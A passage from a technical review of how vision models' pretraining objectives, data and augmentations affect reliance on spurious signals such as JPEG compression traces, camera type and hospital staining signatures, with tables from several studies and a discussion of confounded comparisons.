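Camera traces can't be added afterwards in the same way, so the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find the matching one from the other camera. Models found it less often when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. Some success rates fell from nearly perfect to below 85%. The effect was again largest for caption-trained models.

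The three groups overlap considerably, however. In a separate collection of photographs from Flickr, Ramos and colleagues counted how many of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not:

| Model | Training | Neighbours from the same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Captions | 59.0% |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
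| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Class labels | 53.1% |

The supervised transformer has the lowest figure in the table, and MoCo-v3 is closer to SigLIP than to DINOv2. The models also differ in size and training images. All five supervised ViTs in the study learned from ImageNet-21k, DINO and MoCo-v3 from ImageNet-1K, and the caption-trained models from much larger web collections. Ranking the groups therefore can't show whether the objective or the data made the difference.

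### Strengthening the correlation

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that much of the difference comes from the data. If photographs of one class tend to come from similar cameras or websites, their pixel traces help to predict the label, and training on labels or captions rewards a model for using them. The researchers measured the association between JPEG settings and class labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible):

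$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the usual statistic for how far the counts depart from independence, $n$ is the number of images, and $k$ is the smaller of the number of JPEG settings and the number of classes. The value is 0.047 for ImageNet-1K and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k.

Both values are small, and chance accounts for part of them. Even if settings and labels were unrelated, $V$ would be about $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the number of images. That is 0.03 for ImageNet-1K and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,800 classes. Unless Stojnić and colleagues already corrected for this, the association beyond chance is closer to 0.04 for ImageNet-1K and 0.05 for ImageNet-21k, with ImageNet-21k still higher.

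Four families of supervised models, including ViT and Swin, are available in versions pretrained on each collection. The ImageNet-21k versions identified the traces more accurately and were more distracted by them. In Ghosal and Li's experiments, however, pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds groups in every comparison. The same collection can therefore reduce a model's reliance on backgrounds while increasing its reliance on compression, which counts against any general claim that more data makes models robust. But the two ImageNet collections differ in many ways besides size, and the training recipes differ slightly too.

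For a controlled test, Stojnić and colleagues changed only the compression. They defined 22 JPEG settings, assigned one to each ImageNet-1K class and recompressed every training photograph. Each photograph received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. If the settings are spread evenly over the classes, $V$ equals $p$, so the researchers could set the strength of the correlation directly. They trained a ResNet-50 with label supervision at several correlation strengths.

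As $p$ rose, the network identified JPEG settings more accurately, and compression interfered more with its predictions. Accuracy on the original test photographs hardly changed while the correlation was weak, then fell as it became strong. But accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same rule as the training set, so someone who tested only on those would conclude that the network had improved.

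Training with a strong JPEG correlation also made a network more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not tied to the labels. It became better at detecting whether a photograph had been resized and which company had made the camera. Stojnić and colleagues infer that the network learned to use low-level traces in general. Measurements inside the ResNet-50 support this inference. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet picks up the traces in its early layers and then partly discards them, while one trained with the strong correlation keeps them to the end.

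The supplement repeats the experiment with supervised ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 models, and adding the correlation to the training data made both more sensitive too. So changing the data changes how much supervised transformers rely on the spurious signal, even when the architecture, objective and training recipe stay the same.

Most of the planted correlations are much stronger than the natural one in ImageNet ($V = 0.047$), so they don't show how much of an ordinary model's sensitivity comes from the natural correlation. The best evidence on this is the network trained with $p = 0$, which identified JPEG settings with accuracy close to chance and lower than that of a network trained on the original photographs. Compressing every photograph with a random setting breaks the natural correlation, but it also covers the original traces and shows the network each class under all 22 settings, much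 as augmentation would.

### Correlations in captions

Captions can also be associated with camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million images that still carried a record of their camera settings from Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time.

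The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million each from these images. The first was a random sample, with a $V$ of 0.255 between topics and camera settings. For the second, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, which raised $V$ to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered $V$ to 0.166. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each subset with CLIP's objective. The model trained on the subset with the strongest correlation was the most distracted by camera type and the least accurate on ImageNet classes, while the one trained on the subset with the weakest tended to be the least distracted and the most accurate. A ViT-S/16 showed the same pattern.

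The ResNet-50's ability to identify camera settings did not follow the correlation as clearly. The data thus seem to have affected how much networks rely on camera traces more consistently than how well they encode them. This makes sense if every network picks up some traces and the correlation determines how useful they are. The subsets also contain different mixtures of topics, so the correlation may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

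Stojnić and colleagues did not train DINO, MoCo-v3 or MAE on any of the altered collections. Their results show that the data matter for models trained on labels and captions, but do not show how much a planted correlation would change a self-supervised transformer before its readout.

### Adding DINOv2's augmentations to supervised training

Data augmentation alone could explain the low sensitivity of the DINO family, even if training without labels has no effect. DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo-v3 train on images with randomly altered colours and blur, and most supervised and caption-trained models do not. Augmentation makes the features it alters less useful for the training task, so a model learns to rely on them less.

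Stojnić and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K labels. The standard recipe already used RandAugment, a set of random distortions. To this they added colour jitter, blur and conversion to greyscale, the combination that DINOv2 uses. They also tried a remedy for finished models, a linear layer placed after the network and trained to make JPEG settings hard to identify while keeping the features close to the originals. Distraction is in percentage points, and guessing would identify the JPEG setting 17% of the time:

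| Supervised ResNet-50 | JPEG setting identified | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| With DINOv2's augmentations | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| With the linear layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| With both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

With the labels, images and architecture unchanged, the augmentations cut each kind of distraction roughly in half and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Someone comparing DINO with an ordinary supervised model would have attributed a drop of this kind to the missing labels. The network could still identify JPEG settings well above chance, so the augmentations reduced its reliance on compression more than they reduced the information about compression that it encoded.

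This test used a convolutional network, but Ramos and colleagues had already run a similar one on a transformer. They trained a ViT-B/32 with CLIP's objective on about 15 million captioned images, with and without the same kinds of colour change, greyscale and blur. With these augmentations, the model was much worse at identifying processing such as JPEG compression, and that processing affected its classifications much less. The augmentations had a smaller and less consistent effect on its ability to identify camera settings. The results were similar when the researchers started from an existing OpenCLIP model instead of random weights.

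Augmentation doesn't explain every difference between models. SigLIP encodes less about JPEG settings than some other caption-trained models, although its training doesn't use heavy augmentation either. An augmentation may also help with some spurious signals but not others. Singla and colleagues suspected that heavy augmentation made DeiT rely more on backgrounds, which is compatible with these results because blur and colour changes damage pixel traces but leave most objects recognisable.

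According to Stojnić and colleagues, DINO models are less sensitive to these traces because their training has no "semantic targets", such as labels or captions, so a correlation between cameras and classes does not directly help them. They are not immune, however, because two crops of one photograph come from the same camera and file, so the traces still help to match them. If the photographs in a MoCo-v3 batch were divided evenly among 22 JPEG settings, and the traces survived in both views, the setting alone would supply 4.5 of the 12 bits needed to find the match.

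The claim about semantic targets is plausible, but the augmentation results suggest another explanation, and the two studies can't separate them because every self-supervised model they tested was also trained with strong augmentation. Neither study included MAE, which would help because it uses neither labels nor heavy augmentation. MAE should be about as insensitive to compression as DINO if the absence of labels protects DINO, and more sensitive if augmentation does.

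### Hospital signatures in pathology models

In medicine, pretraining without labels has not prevented reliance on spurious signals. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan them. A slide therefore shows traces of the hospital it came from, which have no bearing on the diagnosis. Developers now pretrain large vision transformers on millions of tissue images, mostly without labels and often with DINOv2's method, then fit small classifiers for particular diagnoses.

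de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. A logistic regression on the frozen features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the type of cancer with only 69% to 83%. The two tasks are not equally hard, since some patches contain too little tissue structure to reveal the cancer. If patches from one slide ended up in both the training and test sets, that would have raised both scores.

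De Jong and colleagues also calculated a robustness index. For each patch, they took the 50 nearest neighbours in feature space and divided the number with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. If 24 neighbours shared the cancer and 30 shared the centre, the index would be 0.8. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

These signatures also lead to wrong answers. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the neighbours responsible for the mistake came from. For the two cancers with data from all five centres, 20% of these neighbours should come from the test patch's own centre if the signature had no effect. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours did. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that nearest-neighbour classifiers got wrong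 because of the centre, so the signature affected a trained readout too.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, added a useful control. They tested 20 pathology models on 20,400 patches from Camelyon, a dataset of tumour and normal tissue, together with a DINOv2 model trained on natural images. For each patch, they compared the distance to the nearest patches with the same tissue type from another hospital with the distance to the nearest patches of the other tissue type from the same hospital. The resulting margin lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that the hospital matters more than the tissue. These are the results for six of the models, with nearest-neighbour accuracy balanced across classes:

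| Model | Tumour or normal | Hospital | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 |
| DINOv2-B, natural images | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 |

The natural-image model identified the hospital with 91.2% accuracy, so general visual features are enough to detect the hospital's signature. All 20 pathology models were better at both identifying the hospital and recognising tumours, so pretraining on tissue apparently improved the encoding of both. In 11 of the 20, the median margin was lower than in the natural-image model, so for a typical patch the hospital signal had become stronger relative to the tissue signal.

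The differences among the pathology models are also too large for the objective to explain. Virchow2, UNI, Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L all used versions of DINOv2's method, yet their median margins range from 0.20 to −0.44. The method's standard augmentations include colour changes and blur, which evidently did not remove the signature. Two crops from one slide always share a hospital, and staining and scanning leave many traces besides overall colour.

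The amount and variety of data probably account for some of the spread. *PathoROB*, a 2026 benchmark covering 34 medical centres, tested 20 models and found that larger models trained on more diverse data were the most robust, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. The models identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier PathoROB result, a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. Larger datasets tend to be used with larger models and newer training methods, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

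Models trained on images and text also did well in PathoROB, and one of them, CONCH, tied for the highest margin in the table. Among natural-image models, however, those trained on captions were the most sensitive to cameras. The results may differ because tissue descriptions contain much information about disease and little about the scanner, whereas web captions correlate with how people took the photographs.

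If a classifier's labelled data links a hospital's signature to a diagnosis, the classifier can learn to predict the diagnosis from that signature. BIFOLD describes a model that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. When Grisi and colleagues fitted linear probes, models with higher median margins lost less accuracy to such shortcuts.

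None of these studies compares the models with supervised transformers pretrained on the same slides, so they can't show whether labels would have strengthened or weakened the signature. They show that developers can reduce it after pretraining. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training with a contrastive loss raised PathoROB's robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366 for every model tested. This version of the index counts only neighbours that match a patch in tissue or hospital, but not both. The scores converged towards about 0.9, and the models that were already robust gained the least. The features separated tissue types almost as well as before.

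## Separating the objective from everything else that differs

The effect of a pretraining objective is the change in a finished classifier's reliance on a spurious signal when the objective changes and everything else stays the same. Let $R(o, D, c, h)$ be that reliance, where $o$ is the objective, $D$ the pretraining images, $c$ the rest of the training recipe and $h$ the readout, including the labelled images it learns from. With the architecture fixed, the effect of using DINO instead of labels is

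$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\text{DINO}, D, c, h)] - \mathbb{E}\,[R(\text{labels}, D, c, h)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over repeated training runs, since two runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce different classifiers. If $\Delta$ is negative, DINO reduces reliance. Comparing two downloaded models measures something else,

$$R(\text{DINO}, D_1, c_1, h_1) - R(\text{labels}, D_2, c_2, h_2),$$

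with one run of each. This difference can be far from $\Delta$ and can even have the opposite sign. Nor does $\Delta$ have a single value, because it can depend on which images, recipe and readout the experimenter holds fixed.

### Objective and correlation together

The training method and the data together determine how much a classifier relies on a spurious signal. If waterbirds and landbirds appear on water equally often, the background doesn't help to predict the label, so a classifier gains no accuracy by using it, whatever the objective. When the background matches the label in 95% of photographs, any classifier can use it to improve its predictions, and the objective can affect how much it does so.

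Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, varied both factors. They pretrained small convolutional networks on pictures of ovals, hearts and squares in which colour predicted shape to a chosen degree. Some networks learned from labels, and others from three methods that match two views of an image (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL). The researchers then froze each network and fitted a linear probe for shape on pictures where colour and shape were unrelated. The probes reached these accuracies, where guessing would give 33%:

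| Pretraining | Colour predicts shape imperfectly or not at all | Colour predicts shape perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | about 100% | 44.0% |
| Two views (average of three methods) | about 100% | 82.7% |

When the correlation was made perfect, the supervised features dropped 56 points and the self-supervised ones dropped 17. The 39-point difference appears only when labels and a perfect correlation occur together, so neither the training nor the data alone explains it. Ordinary autoencoders, which reconstruct the whole picture without masking, stayed at about 50% regardless of the correlation.

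The table measures what the networks encoded, because the probes were trained on pictures in which colour and shape were uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues also trained probes on pictures where colour predicted shape perfectly. On uncorrelated pictures, these probes scored about 33% for every group of objectives. Although the self-supervised networks encoded shape well, the classifiers built on them relied on colour as completely as the supervised ones did. The objective therefore had a large effect on what the network encoded, but no visible effect on the classifier's reliance on colour when the probes were trained on the correlated pictures.

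The researchers repeated the experiment with real images, choosing training examples so that the label went with a hospital (Camelyon17, tissue) or a region of the world (FMoW, satellite photographs). They tested on new data from outside the training set, after fitting the probe to a small sample of it. Camelyon17 figures are average accuracies and FMoW figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Training data | Camelyon17, labels | Camelyon17, two views | FMoW, labels | FMoW, two views |
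|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.8% | 89.8% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 81.5% | 85.7% | 32.3% | 30.0% |
| Correlation of 1 | 73.4% | 80.9% | 25.7% | 26.9% |

Supervised networks lost more accuracy than self-supervised ones on both datasets as the correlation grew. On FMoW, they went from 6 points ahead to about 1 point behind. Part of every loss may come from the selection, which left fewer and less varied training images.

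These results seem to contradict Hamidieh and colleagues, whose self-supervised ResNets had much lower worst-group accuracy than supervised ones on Spurious CIFAR-10. They too fitted probes on balanced data, so the readout doesn't explain the disagreement, but the strength of the correlation might. Their datasets contained counterexamples, and in the experiment with coloured shapes, self-supervision had an advantage only when there were none. Datasets of photographs nearly always include some counterexamples, so the results at a correlation of 1 probably overstate the benefit of self-supervision in ordinary use.

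The comparison also depends on whether the corrupted images are in pretraining or in the later task. According to *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022), contrastive learning usually loses less accuracy than supervised learning when the later task's images are corrupted, but it loses more when the pretraining images have shuffled patches or altered pixels.

### Pretraining images

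The effects of the training images and the objective are easily confused, as in Shkolnikov (2026). He fitted linear probes to estimate finger-joint angles from frozen features. A large vision transformer trained on labels explained 38% of the variance in the angles, while DINOv3, CLIP and three other models each explained about 55%. He concluded that the training objective drives the difference. But the supervised transformer was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while CLIP and DINOv3 were trained on more than a hundred times as many images. In the same study, moving a supervised convolutional network from ImageNet-1K to the larger ImageNet collection raised its score from 40.5% to 45.5%, which closed about a third of its gap to the models near 55% without changing the objective.

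Differences in pretraining data can bias a comparison of objectives in either direction, depending on the spurious signal. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped against misleading backgrounds in tests by Ghosal and Li, but was associated with greater sensitivity to compression in tests by Stojnić and colleagues. Comparing DINO, trained on ImageNet-1K, with a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k labels therefore probably favours the supervised model on backgrounds and DINO on compression. Comparing DINOv2 with DeiT probably favours DINOv2 on backgrounds, because DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. How that curated collection affects sensitivity to compression is unknown, because no supervised model has been trained on the same images.

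### Augmentation and training length

The gap in Relative Core Sensitivity between DeiT and the original supervised ViT suggests that the training recipe can matter as much as the presence of labels. Augmentation is the part of the recipe most likely to distort a comparison. When Stojnić and colleagues added DINOv2's augmentations to supervised training, sensitivity to compression and camera traces fell by roughly half. Comparing DINO with an ordinary supervised model therefore favours DINO on these signals. A comparison with DeiT may also favour DINO on backgrounds, if Singla and colleagues are right to suspect that DeiT's augmentations increase its reliance on them.

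Giving every model the same augmentations is difficult because different objectives benefit from different ones. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves colour changes, greyscale and blur out of MAE's training because they can harm pixel reconstruction. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that contrastive features emphasise spurious noise without augmentation, and that cropping alone leaves a strong mixture of colour features. Using only crops and flips would therefore suit MAE but handicap a contrastive model such as MoCo-v3.

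DINO raises the same difficulty, because its local crops are part of both the augmentation and the loss. Removing them would also weaken the model. With ViT-S, DINO beats other self-supervised methods by 3.5 points under a linear probe and 7.9 points under nearest neighbours. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* attributes this lead to the combination of the teacher and the local crops.

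There may be no neutral recipe, because self-supervised methods depend more on their augmentations than supervised training does. Van Assel and colleagues predict this with a linear model and illustrate it on CIFAR-10 with VICReg, a self-supervised method that matches two views of each image. Heavy fog damaged VICReg's features much more than a supervised network's, and adding light fog to VICReg's augmentations improved the separation between classes. So an experimenter who fixes the augmentations also decides how well the self-supervised model can do. A fairer design would train every objective under several recipes and report $\Delta$ for each.

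Training length is also hard to match, because an epoch of one method can require much more computation than an epoch of another. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that 1,600 epochs of MAE with a ViT-L took 31 hours, while 300 epochs of MoCo-v3 took 36 hours on the same hardware. Each MoCo-v3 epoch therefore took about six times as long.

Models that process the same number of images in training can also differ greatly in how many of those images are distinct. DINOv2's largest model and MAE's ViT-L each processed about 2 billion images, counting repeats, but DINOv2 was trained on each of its 142 million images about 14 times and MAE on each ImageNet photograph about 1,600 times. Longer training could strengthen a shortcut or give the network time to learn the object, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

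### A frozen probe or full fine-tuning

Different objectives gain different amounts from a better readout. On the original Camelyon17 data, Shi and colleagues compared a probe fitted on the training hospitals with one fitted on a little data from the new hospital:

| Pretraining | Probe from training hospitals | Probe from new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 79.4% | 86.8% |
| Two views | 81.0% | 89.8% |
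| Autoencoders | 55.2% | 86.9% |

The autoencoders look far worse than the supervised network with the first probe but equal it with the second. Someone who used only the first probe might conclude that reconstruction loses the tissue information, when the probe had failed to use it. Deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds has a similar effect.

Fine-tuning also changes the features, and the speed of that change may depend on the pretraining objective. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* reports that models pretrained on images and text "forget" a shortcut faster than fully supervised ones when fine-tuned on labelled data. The difference between objectives could therefore be larger after a short fine-tuning run than after a long one.

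Frozen probes probably put MAE at a disadvantage, because its features are harder for a linear layer to use. Full fine-tuning probably narrows the differences between models, because they all end up training on the same labels. The worst comparison is between a fine-tuned supervised model and a DINO model under a frozen probe, because the bias can go either way, depending on how many counterexamples the labelled data contain.

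### Accuracy and the choice of photographs

Absolute drops in accuracy favour the weaker model, which under a linear probe is often the self-supervised one, because it has less accuracy to lose. On FMoW, before any change of region, the supervised network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 38.7% for the methods that match views and 27.8% for the autoencoders. In new regions, the supervised network lost 37.7 points, the view-matching methods 9.1 and the autoencoders 5.0. The autoencoders lost the fewest points, but they started too low to lose 37.7, and the supervised network was still the most accurate in the new regions. Here the supervised network also lost the largest proportion of its accuracy, so its greater sensitivity isn't only an artefact of its higher starting accuracy.

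Kang and colleagues avoided some of this problem by basing their main comparison on photographs that all three of their models classified correctly, but this introduces a selection effect. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of waterbirds, 900 on water and 100 on land. One model relies on the background and classifies only the 900 on water correctly. Another relies on the bird and is right 90% of the time on either background. Both models classify 810 of the photographs correctly, all of them on water. The comparison therefore excludes the 90 photographs on land that only the second model classifies correctly, and these best reveal the difference between the models.

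Removing patches from the remaining 810 photographs could still detect the first model's reliance on water, so the selection doesn't make such a test useless. But it does make each model's result depend on which other models are in the study. If a weak third model is added, only the photographs it also gets right remain, and these probably show the object more clearly. MAE's mistakes could therefore change DINO's average. It is unknown which model this favours, or what net effect MAE's practice with missing patches has on a test that deletes them.

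### One checkpoint per objective

Most comparisons use a single public model for each objective, so their standard errors cover variation between photographs but not between training runs.

Shi and colleagues ran each method ten times on Camelyon17, so their results show how much a single run can mislead. When hospital and label were perfectly correlated, supervised networks averaged 73.4% (standard deviation about 6 points) and BYOL averaged 74.8% (about 5 points). If the results are normally distributed, a single supervised run would beat a single BYOL run 43% of the time. SimSiam averaged 82.1% (standard deviation only about 1 point), yet a single supervised run would still beat a single SimSiam run about 8% of the time.

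These were convolutional networks trained on a narrow dataset. Large transformers trained on ImageNet may vary less, but one checkpoint of each model isn't enough to tell. This problem doesn't systematically favor either objective, but it makes small differences hard to attribute to the choice of objective.

### Studies with matched training

Of the transformer studies, Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, held the most factors constant. They pretrained a ViT-B/16 from scratch with each of seven objectives, using the same 224 by 224 frames from a video collection and 80,000 updates each time. They then froze the networks and trained the same small readouts on them. On ImageNet-1K, the image version of DINOv2's method reached 62.2% and the image version of MAE reached 42.7%. The order reversed on estimating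 how a camera had turned between video frames, where DINOv2's method reached 45.2% and MAE reached 86.2%.

Different self-supervised objectives therefore lead to very different encodings, even with the same architecture and images. If camera angle correlated with the label in some dataset, the angle would be easier to read out from MAE's features than the object. This is an inference, because Englert and Dubbelman tested no spurious signals and trained no supervised model. They also report no repeated runs. They matched the number of updates across objectives but not the computation, and runs took between 144 and 224 GPU-hours. The short schedule may handicap MAE, which normally trains for much longer.

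*Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues, 2026) compared public ViT-B/16 models on grading the clarity of emeralds from 37 photographs. It held only the architecture and readouts fixed. The supervised model and MAE had learned from ImageNet, but SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 had learned from much larger collections. With logistic regression, the supervised model scored 0.768 and MAE 0.636, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a classifier built from decision trees, MAE scored 0.713 and the supervised model 0.604. This reversal is weak evidence about the features, because random numbers in place of features scored 0.689 with the tree-based classifier.

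The researchers' second experiment comes closer to measuring reliance. They drew dark flaws into photographs of 21 clean emeralds and counted how often the predicted grade changed. It changed for 8 stones with SigLIP 2, 4 with the supervised model, 1 with DINOv3 and none with MAE. Flaws are the core feature here, so a strong response is desirable, and the test doesn't show whether the models use anything spurious. Editing the white backdrop or the lighting and counting grade changes again would test for that.

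An appendix to *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation*, by Tamim, Alim and colleagues (2026), compares ViT-B/16 models from different kinds of pretraining. In their system, CLIP classifies a stream of photographs and stores some of them with its predicted labels. A second model finds stored photographs similar to each new one, and their labels adjust CLIP's answer. Only the second model changes. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the best gains in accuracy were:

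| Model that finds similar photographs | Pretraining images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| BEiT | ImageNet-21k | 0.01 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K | 0.09 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K | 0.17 |
| Supervised ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1K | 4.75 |
| DINOv2-B | 142 million images | 9.88 |

DINO and DINOv2 have related objectives but very different gains, and Tamim and colleagues conclude that the data and recipe matter as well as the category of objective. In the same table, BEiT and the supervised ViT differ by almost 5 points despite being pretrained on similar images. Labels may well account for much of that gap, although the supervised model had additional training on ImageNet-1K and the test uses ImageNet classes. The appendix measures how useful the neighbours are. Backgrounds could affect that result, but the measurement doesn't isolate their effect. The repeated runs change the order of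 the test photographs but not the pretraining.

| Study | Architecture | Pretraining images | Recipe | Includes labels and self-supervision | Tests a spurious signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Englert and Dubbelman | ViT-B/16 | Same | Same updates, different augmentations | No | No |
| Hackett and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Different | Different | Yes | No |
| Tamim and colleagues (appendix) | ViT-B/16 | Different | Different | Yes | No |
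| Stojnić and colleagues (planted JPEG correlation) | ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 | Same, apart from compression | Same | No, labels only | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Convolutional | Same | Same augmentations, other settings tuned for each method | Yes | Yes |

### Transformers trained on biased images

No published study appears to have trained supervised and self-supervised vision transformers from scratch on the same deliberately biased images. Shi and colleagues come closest, but their networks differed in width. On the coloured shapes, their supervised network had twice as many channels in its first layer as the self-supervised ones and an output vector eight times as long.

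The experiment with planted JPEG correlations would be a good starting point because it already includes supervised transformers, each trained for 300 epochs. Training DINO, MoCo-v3 and MAE on the same files would add the self-supervised objectives. Each would need several runs at each correlation strength and two readouts, one fitted on images with the correlation and one on images without it. DINO's augmentations include blur, which weakens compression traces, so the comparison would also need a supervised model trained with those augmentations.

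How the correlation is planted may also matter. In a further test, Stojnić and colleagues tied every image in some classes to one JPEG setting, instead of some images in every class, and this seemed to make a ResNet-50 more sensitive. They got similar results by resizing images instead of recompressing them, so resizing could help check whether a difference between objectives is specific to JPEG. Neither signal can replace a background, so a complete comparison would also need objects pasted onto chosen scenes, in enough images to pretrain a transformer.
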